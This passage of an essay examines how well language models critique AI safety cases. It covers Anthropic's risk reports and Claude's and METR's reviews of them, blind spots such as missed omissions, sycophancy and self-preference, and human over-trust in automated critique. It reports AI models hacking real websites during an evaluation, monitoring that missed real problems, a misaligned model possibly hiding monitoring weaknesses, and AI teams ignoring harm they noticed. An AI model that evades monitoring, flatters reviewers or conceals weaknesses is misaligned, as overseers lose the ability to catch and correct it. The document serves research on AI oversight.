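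The review also doesn't show how much the model missed. Anthropic accepted all three criticisms, which suggests good precision, but three is a small sample and Anthropic was judging a review of its own work by its own model. Anthropic also chose the question and the records. A model might be lenient towards models of its own kind, which researchers have tested in separate experiments. Still, Claude's review criticised Anthropic for withholding information, and Anthropic could have left the review out if it wanted only praise.

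### Guessing the weakest point of the monitoring

Anthropic also asked its models a question closer to finding the weakest assumption in a safety case. It monitors how staff use its models, mostly by having other Claude models read records of their work, and it knows of some simple ways to disable this monitoring. According to thezvi, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and none of them mentioned these ways to disable it.

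This result is mildly reassuring for Anthropic, since a model that does not know about a weakness cannot exploit it, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model as a safety reviewer. It is also hard to interpret. The models had to guess, so they may have known too little about the system. But a misaligned model would have a reason to hide such a weakness, and the developer would see the same answer in both cases. A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking a model to review something it has no stake in, such as a train's braking system, but not when the safety case is about the model itself.

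A smaller example from the same commentary is more favourable. A METR staff member tried to break Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. At first thezvi thought this was fine. Claude Opus, which thezvi was using to help edit the post, pointed out that the result was less reassuring than it seemed, because the new vulnerabilities could be serious and still be less severe than the known ones. The model caught a faulty inference that an experienced reader had accepted, although one anecdote does not show how often that happens.

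### METR's review and outside criticism

METR reviewed the misalignment section two months after Anthropic published the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

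The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they disagreed with Anthropic about why. They thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

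This review comes closer to a ranking than the others do, because it separates the premises that support the conclusion from those that add little. The conclusion depends mostly on claims about what models cannot yet do, and much less on claims that the models are well aligned or that safeguards would stop them. If that is right, the conclusion could fail as soon as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes, which a list of faults alone would not have shown.

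Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claude's review had also found part of the draft more reassuring than the internal record. The two reviewers had different access and addressed different questions, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that outsiders were getting too favourable a picture.

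In the longest public critique, thezvi goes through all eight claims and challenges Claim 7 in particular, arguing that ruling out eight dangers Anthropic had thought about is weak evidence about the ones it had not. Those eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic had not planned its defences around them. Thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, citing an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review that it started after similar events at OpenAI. This is more relevant evidence that ordinary oversight can fail than the CrowdStrike crash is, because it involves AI models at the company whose oversight is in question.

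Another objection concerns Claim 5, which assumes that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one. If each of ten attempts had a 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 89%, but only if the chances were independent. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that removes false alarms, and in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. If the monitoring always misses the same type of problem, a model could make all ten attempts without being caught.

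The ratings are also inconsistent. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to "low" out of caution, and said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But Claim 8 rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than this one part of it. A reader can find this inconsistency without any knowledge of AI by comparing two sentences many pages apart.

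### Comparing the reviewers

| Reviewer | Access | Aim | Main premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, on DeepMind | Published documents and a clarification from DeepMind | Show that the case does not justify using the model | Severe harm requires exceptional stealth; tests would reveal hidden abilities; human oversight works |
| Claude Mythos 5, on Anthropic | Draft report, internal messages, documents and code | Check for misleading statements, omissions and excessive redaction | Good results in alignment tests are reliable; the draft reflects what the company knows |
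| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic | Internal version of the report | Judge whether the risk is low and the argument adequate | Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk; its monitoring is as strong as it looks |
| thezvi, on Anthropic | Public report | Assess each claim | The eight routes to catastrophe are enough; safeguards would limit unnoticed misalignment; monitoring would catch repeated attempts |

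All four reviewers doubted in some way that a developer's tests and checks would reveal a dangerous model. That agreement across two companies suggests a real weakness in current AI safety cases, but the same objection would fit almost any safety case for an AI model. Claude's version was much more useful because it named a mechanism that had failed, which the records made possible.

The people who reviewed DeepMind's case criticized its theory of how harm happens, while Claude's review focused on whether the evidence was sound and complete. This could reflect a difference between people and models, but the reviewers' instructions explain it at least as well. These reviews don't show that Claude would have missed the problem with Claim 6, or that METR's staff would have found the leaked evaluations if they could have searched Anthropic's Slack. A fair comparison would give people and a model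 the same documents and have each name the weakest premise before seeing the other's answer.

Scoring the answers would still be difficult. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying companies' safety cases is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims and DeepMind's explicit argument are a step towards such claims. But Anthropic does not strictly define its ratings of "low" and "very low", so two reviewers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether a claim is true.

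### A premise missing from the February report

Anthropic's August report also revealed an unstated premise in its February report. Since May 2025, Anthropic had used filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody would have seen a warning.

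The February report did not include these platforms as a source of risk. Its argument therefore relied on the false assumption that the filters ran wherever outsiders could use the models. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", and says that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely.

A careful person or model reading the February report could have asked whether the filters covered all traffic, but only someone with access to the company's systems could have answered. A reviewer with only the text can at best identify a hidden premise and ask about it, which is valuable if the developer has to answer.

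Anthropic used a model to check whether anyone had exploited the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people wrote on the platforms during the period and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. This is a good use of a model in a safety review, because no team of people could have read 133 million exchanges. But the conclusion now depends on the new premise that Claude Sonnet 5 missed few harmful conversations, which staff cannot check by reading only the flagged ones.

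### How METR's judgements changed

Experts' views of which premises are weak can also change within months. METR's first review of Anthropic's arguments, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in March and had to write two versions of its review because Anthropic revised the report in the meantime.

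METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and published two versions of the review in May. The section addresses the danger that AI models could speed up AI development so much that people lose control of it. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

The main doubt in May was whether the argument supported its conclusion. In November, METR also doubted one of Anthropic's factual claims. Anthropic had said in August that it had not yet reached its early warning threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already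 crossed the threshold.

Better access probably contributed to this. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but the redactions prevent them from checking.

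A committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions. These include estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

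Anyone who uses expert reviews like these to test a language model would need to record when the experts wrote them and what they had seen. If a model read only the public August report and accepted Anthropic's statement about the threshold, its answer would fit the evidence it had but would be scored as a miss against METR's November review.

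## Known blind spots of model critics

The reviews of real safety documents could not separate a model's own weaknesses from the limits of its instructions and access. Controlled experiments can do this by changing one thing at a time, such as deleting a line or adding the user's opinion. They mostly use poems, medical notes, code and exam questions, so a developer has to judge how far the results apply to safety cases.

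### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify what was missing when given a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program would make no mistakes. When three of the models looked for inserted lines instead, they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

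In *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook deleted lines because attention, the mechanism they use to look up relevant parts of a text, has nothing to look up where a line is missing. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A reviewer of a safety case can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are. The project's leaderboard still covers only the original 14 models, so it does not show whether newer ones do better.

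Later experiments found the same weakness in a more realistic task. Doctors use AI tools to write notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes and removed one fact, such as an allergy, or added or altered one. They tried eight ways of asking a GPT model to judge a note against the transcript. When a fact was wrong, the model scored the flawed note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. A Gemini model showed the same gap. Physicians may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors.

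The best of the eight methods did somewhat better on critical facts (68%) than on peripheral ones (57%). But more votes, different wording and automatic rewriting of the prompt did not make the judges usable. What helped was to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one:

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Accurate notes that it flagged |
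|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary methods | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. The comparison favours the single prompt, because it had a large reasoning budget while the ordinary methods ran with reasoning off. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, though an independent clinician checked their ratings of how serious a missing fact was.

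These results suggest that a checklist of general questions, such as whether the argument is circular, may expose fewer gaps than one about the particular system. Scoring a note on several general qualities correctly ordered only 57% of the pairs with a missing fact. A checklist of about 25 items written for each consultation raised this to 65%, and a list of about 62 facts raised it to 82%. For the drone, a reviewer could list every component in the wiring diagram and ask whether the safety case covers its failure. That would bring up the voltage sensor shared by the two low-battery warnings, which the safety case never mentions.

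Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* why a list of a safety case's unstated premises needs a reliable source. They asked models which words in a short list met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at writing out the full set. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when writing out the set. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1, but only where a compact rule defined the answer, and no such rule picks out a safety case's unstated premises.

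When models reviewed answer lists with planted mistakes, they detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. Chen and colleagues point out that repeated review can therefore make a list less complete, because reviewers keep removing items but rarely restore any. A developer who uses a model to tidy up a list of hazards runs the same risk.

An unstated premise is probably harder to find than any of these omissions. The models in AbsenceBench and the medical test had a complete source to compare with, whereas GPT-3.5 had only the claim itself when it missed implicit assumptions in the CoDefeater trial. Design documents can supply part of such a source, but they won't include a premise that their authors also overlooked.

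### Long documents

Length makes omissions harder to find even in short texts. Fu and colleagues found that models scored worse at finding omissions in poems as the poems got longer, although most of the texts tested were under 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Length explained about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but only 19% on lists of numbers and 8% on code. In tests where a model only has to find a sentence that doesn't belong, length starts to matter above about 100,000 tokens. A model that can find any sentence in a 300-page safety case may therefore still miss an omission from it.

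Models can also miss a gap when the missing fact is repeated elsewhere. Clinical notes often state a fact under two headings, and Fox and colleagues sometimes removed the main statement and left the other. The best ordinary method then put only 53% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 69% when every mention of the fact was removed. In a safety case, a summary might mention that the two warnings are independent while the section that depends on this gives no support for it. A model could find the sentence in the summary and treat the premise as supported.

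Extra material can also distract a model reviewer. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reports that when models were given a paper's figures as well as its text, they scored the paper slightly higher and detected fewer errors.

GPT-5.5 found more planted errors when it used OpenAIReview to review a document in parts. But a reviewer that reads one passage at a time can connect two distant premises only if its running summary keeps the relevant details, such as which sensor each warning uses. None of these experiments moved two related premises further apart while keeping the rest of the document the same, so they don't show how much distance alone reduces accuracy.

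### Agreeing with the author

A model may also detect a problem but not mention it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts leaving out an uncomfortable concern as one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

Most sycophancy experiments measure open agreement with the user. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models factual questions, adding the user's opinion in 21 wordings. Wrong opinions made every model less accurate. The most damaging wording presented the opinion as shared, as in "we think the answer is X", and cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. Whether users claimed to be experts themselves made almost no difference. Larger models were less affected by wrong opinions.

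Newer models resist some kinds of pressure and not others. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal choices with no right answer, such as what to call a cat. Ending the question with "right?" instead of asking it neutrally made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. But when the user stated a preference plainly, as in "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after the plain statement. Parikh concludes that newer models respond to the form of the request and have not learned to discount the user's wishes in general. A developer who wants an honest review should therefore avoid signaling that they have settled on the argument.

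Model critics are likely to go along with false assumptions most often in difficult safety cases. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested models by asking them to prove theorems that researchers had subtly made false. The models were more likely to go along with a false theorem if they struggled with the original problem. Several remedies reduced this, but none eliminated it.

A confident style can also influence a model that has no user to please. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a more cautious style while keeping the content the same. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed both versions and consistently preferred the confident one. Much of this effect may be a penalty for caution, because the cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, compared with 1.5 in the originals,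 while the confident versions differed much less from the originals. *When AI reviews science* (2026) supports this reading. It found that cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, while bold wording did not raise them. A model reviewing a safety case could therefore mark down a developer for being open about uncertainty.

### Asking for the flaws

Asking a model for the strongest counter-case should offset its tendency to agree, but it may also produce objections to sound arguments. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check programs for security flaws. They kept the code fixed and asked the models either to confirm that it met security standards or to look for threats. The models flagged more code when asked to look for threats, but a flag was about as likely to be correct under either request. The models often changed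 their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw.

Shahriar and colleagues found that model critics were more susceptible to the wording of the request (an average of 33.2% on their measure) than to the result of an earlier scan (23.5%) or the programmer's reputation (18.4%). The effect of reputation may depend on the task, because *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that the author's identity hardly affected reviews of papers.

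Asking a model for more detail can make it more likely to reject correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models judged whether programs were correct. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Further corrections to the answer key reduced the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%, so some of the rejections had been justified, but the increase remained. All six models showed an increase, including the recent GPT-6 Luna (2.6 points).

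Neither experiment included a request for a counter-case to a whole argument, but they are another reason to try that request on arguments known to be sound. *Euston* (2026) describes this precaution for theorems, and its test contains equal numbers of true and false ones.

### Favouring similar models

A language model may be too lenient when it reviews a safety case it helped write or one about a model like itself. Claude declared this conflict of interest in its review of Anthropic's report. Such a bias is hard to measure. A model may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains.

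*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each model's ranking of its own medical answers with other models' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in less than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymising a safety case would probably not help much.

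Model critics also favor other models that make mistakes similar to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade answers from many others without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

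*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple explanation that doesn't depend on a judge favoring particular models. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a model that treats two sensors as independent won't flag that assumption in a safety case.

Some newer studies find little or no bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' scores with human scores and found no preference for a model's own family in any of the three families tested. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of it among leading models. The bias seems to depend on the task and the model, so a developer can't assume it is present or absent. Using a critic from another company is an easy precaution.

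### When two critics miss the same flaw

A second critic is useful only if it catches flaws that the first misses. Suppose a set of safety cases contains 100 flaws, and critics A and B each miss 20 of them.

1. If their mistakes are independent, B misses 20% of the 20 flaws that A missed. Both miss 4 of the 100.
2. If similar training makes the flaws that A missed harder for B as well, B might miss half of those 20. Both then miss 10.
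3. If they have learned exactly the same blind spots, both miss all 20, and B adds nothing.

Adding more critics does not solve this. Suppose that 10 of the 100 flaws are of a type that no current model notices, and that each critic independently misses 10 of the other 90. Each still misses 20 in total, but the combined results are very different:

| Number of critics | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
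|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The share that all the critics miss never falls below 10%, however many critics the developer adds. The blind spot has the same effect as the drone's shared voltage sensor.

Kim, Garg and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how similar language models' mistakes are. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but only by about 2 to 8 percentage points. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

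These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They do not measure the joint miss rate in the table, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. But they make it hard to believe that the models' errors are independent, and choosing critics from different companies seems to reduce the overlap only modestly.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers and correcting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and the exam questions used are very different from safety cases. In the more recent tests, different models found different errors planted in research papers, so a mixed panel can still catch errors that a single model would miss.

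Human reviews may be losing their independence too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that reviews of the same paper increasingly raise the same points, though it does not establish how much of the change comes from reviewers using language models.

### Critique in teams and debate

Letting critics respond to each other does not necessarily help either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single Claude model with a team of nine copies, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both, so the models had to choose a compromise.

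The teams chose less safe compromises than single models did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single model's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

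Srinivasan and colleagues then tried adding separate reviewers, having programmers review each other, and having a manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of this reliably made the teams as safe as a single model. The most reliable remedy was to make one member responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

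The main reason seems to be that responsibility was spread too thinly. Team members tested the complete program less often than a model working alone did, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. These differences statistically explained 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. A group of critics that each check one branch of a safety case could fail in the same way, with none of them checking whether the branches together support the main claim. The developer could assign one critic to check this.

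This experiment is limited as evidence about critique because the teams were writing software. Every member of a team also ran the same model, so the experiment does not show whether critics from different model families would have done better.

Debate gives models a stronger reason to disagree, since each has to defend an opposing answer. Goel and colleagues suggest studying how similarity between models affects debate, but their measure works only on questions with fixed answers. The effect of similarity could be large, because if neither debater realises that the two warnings share a sensor, neither can tell the judge.

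### Unstable lists and rankings

A model's objections can also change from one run to the next. The models tested on SPOT's published errors rarely found the same error again when rerun. In Fox and colleagues' test, the ordinary methods gave the same verdict on a note 93.2% of the time, but they consistently missed the omissions. On a smaller set of notes, the best ordinary method correctly ordered 53% to 65% of the pairs with a missing fact, depending on the run. Listing the facts first raised and narrowed that range to 77% to 80%.

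Running a model many times and pooling its objections finds more of the real problems, but someone then has to choose among the objections. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, tried this on ten research papers. Independent runs covered 44.9% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Removing duplicates and asking for new objections in their place increased this to 78.7%, but used about five times as many tokens.

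Parsa and Rezaei then cut a pool of 256 objections down to 32. When the human reviews guided the selection, 32 objections kept all of the pool's coverage, which was 79.3% with serious issues weighted more heavily. Selection methods that saw only the paper kept just 40% to 44%. The models had written the important objections, but these methods failed to pick them out. Naming a single weakest premise means cutting the list much further. The sample was only ten papers, and the result also depended on how the software matched objections to the human reviews.

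Rewording a question can change the answers as much as switching models. In Parikh's experiment, models answered yes to 48% of the neutral questions in one wording, 31% when the question named both options, and 71% when it asked whether to "go with" one. The models' order was more stable, so comparing several safety cases under one prompt is probably safer than relying on a single verdict. Vasu and colleagues likewise found that rewording their reviewers' instructions did not change the direction of any effect.

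Different models' ratings of importance also tend to differ unless the grades are defined. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much each medical detail mattered, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.18. With written criteria for each grade, it was 0.66, although the two figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of details. A developer who asks a model for the weakest premise can define "weakest" in writing, then check the answer by giving the same definition to a model from another family.

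## How people use and over-trust automated critique

A model's critique affects a safety case only through the engineer or regulator who reads it, and that person may trust it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, someone follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

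For a reader of a safety case, a commission error usually means acting on a false alarm, such as redesigning a sound battery monitor. An omission error means missing a flaw that the model did not flag, such as the drone's two low-battery warnings relying on the same sensor. Omission errors are usually more dangerous, because the drone goes into service with the flaw.

### Combining people and AI

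*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a regulator does when approving or rejecting a safety case.

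The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The meta-analysis gives two examples from one set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who is worse than a model at finding flaws may also be bad at telling which of the model's objections are right.

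Most of those experiments used older types of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and the averages cover very different tasks, but the results agree with the earlier ones even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

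### Following wrong advice

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average accuracy of 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

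*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
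|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience also helped with false alarms. When an AI wrongly marked aneurysms on brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 23% of readings unremarkable, down from 63%. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change, but the study had only nine readers.

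People do not always defer to an AI's judgment. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reported 86 instances in which most radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. But this count excludes any instances in which most of the radiologists accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

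In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader of a mammogram was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. Notes by physicians who had the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

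### Missing what the model did not flag

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured omission errors by planting 48 problems in 12 short programs and having 29 developers write 72 reviews of them. The developers worked alone on a third of the reviews, started from a review by GPT-4 on another third, and started from a review that listed every planted problem on the rest. The researchers told them that a model had written that last kind of review too.

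| Starting point | Planted problems it contained | Planted problems in the final review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% (median) |
| GPT-4's review | 42% (average) | 50% (median) |
| Complete review | 100% | Usually 100% |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review added very little to it, like the contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques. If these developers had searched as well as those working alone, they should have found about half of the 58% of problems that GPT-4 missed, for a total of about 71%. They may have fallen short partly because the problems GPT-4 missed were also harder for people. With only 24 reviews of each type, the experiment can't rule out that GPT-4's review halved or doubled the odds of finding a given problem.

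The developers' comments suggest that GPT-4's review changed how they searched. Those who started from its review commented on 371 different lines of code between them, mostly lines it had mentioned, compared with 484 for those working alone. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and their final reviews were longer, but the additional issues were mainly minor. In one serious bug that GPT-4 missed, a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Starting from GPT-4's review did not save the developers time or make them more confident in their own reviews.

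A current model would leave fewer gaps than GPT-4 did, but the results suggest that people tend not to fill the gaps a model leaves. Physicians may have a similar difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. They expect it to grow as systems become more reliable, because people then give more weight to the absence of an alert. They also expect hospitals to overlook it, since the record of a missed diagnosis would show only that a clinician missed it. They have not tested either prediction.

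### False doubt and false confidence

Viger argues that using a model to generate defeaters carries little risk because a made-up defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, so at worst it makes engineers too cautious.

A single mistaken objection rarely does much harm. If GPT-4 wrongly flags a drone's battery monitor as unreliable, an engineer checks the monitor and loses an hour. Even an engineer who believes the objection will usually just add a test. But an unnecessary fix can be dangerous. If the engineer adds an automatic shutdown to guard against a battery fault that doesn't exist, the shutdown itself could crash the drone.

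The argument fails when people treat the list as complete. A regulator who sees five minor objections may conclude that the model looked for major ones and found none. Viger's talk warns that a related tool, which identifies the parts of a safety case that a design change affects, could miss critical parts. A list of defeaters carries the same risk. As a safeguard, Viger proposes that engineers also search for themselves, but Tufano's developers were free to do that and added little.

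Investigating false doubts also leaves less time for real ones. Under Assurance 2.0, someone has to resolve the weak objections too, and Barrett and colleagues note that the order in which engineers tackle objections can greatly affect the effort required. Suppose an engineer has time to investigate 12 objections, and the list contains three strong and nine weak ones. The engineer will reach all three strong ones. If a model adds 18 weak objections and the engineer cannot tell which are strong, the engineer will reach only 1.2 of the three strong ones on average (12 × 3/30).

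Developers may ignore an automated code reviewer that makes too many bad comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the changes took longer to close on average. One developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) recalls that the first review bots were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". If a language model raises enough false doubts about a safety case, reviewers may stop reading before they reach the objection that matters and trust the case more than they should.

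### Revising until the critic is silent

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that an author revise a program until the model has no more suggestions, up to a set number of rounds. Someone then decides whether the program also needs human review. Developers could easily do the same with a safety case, but if the model found nothing wrong with the final draft, that would be weaker evidence than if it had found nothing wrong with the first.

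*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much weaker. A model revised research papers in response to another model's reviews, and the researchers compared the reviews of 22 papers before and after revision. Of the original objections, 230 disappeared. Rewriting could not have resolved 56 of these, because they asked for things like new comparisons. Human annotators judged that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174 (47%), so only about 35% of the objections that disappeared had been answered. Some probably disappeared by chance, since models' objections vary between runs.

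Suppose a regulator receives 100 safety cases, 20 of which have a fatal flaw. A critic flags 16 of the 20 and none of the sound cases.

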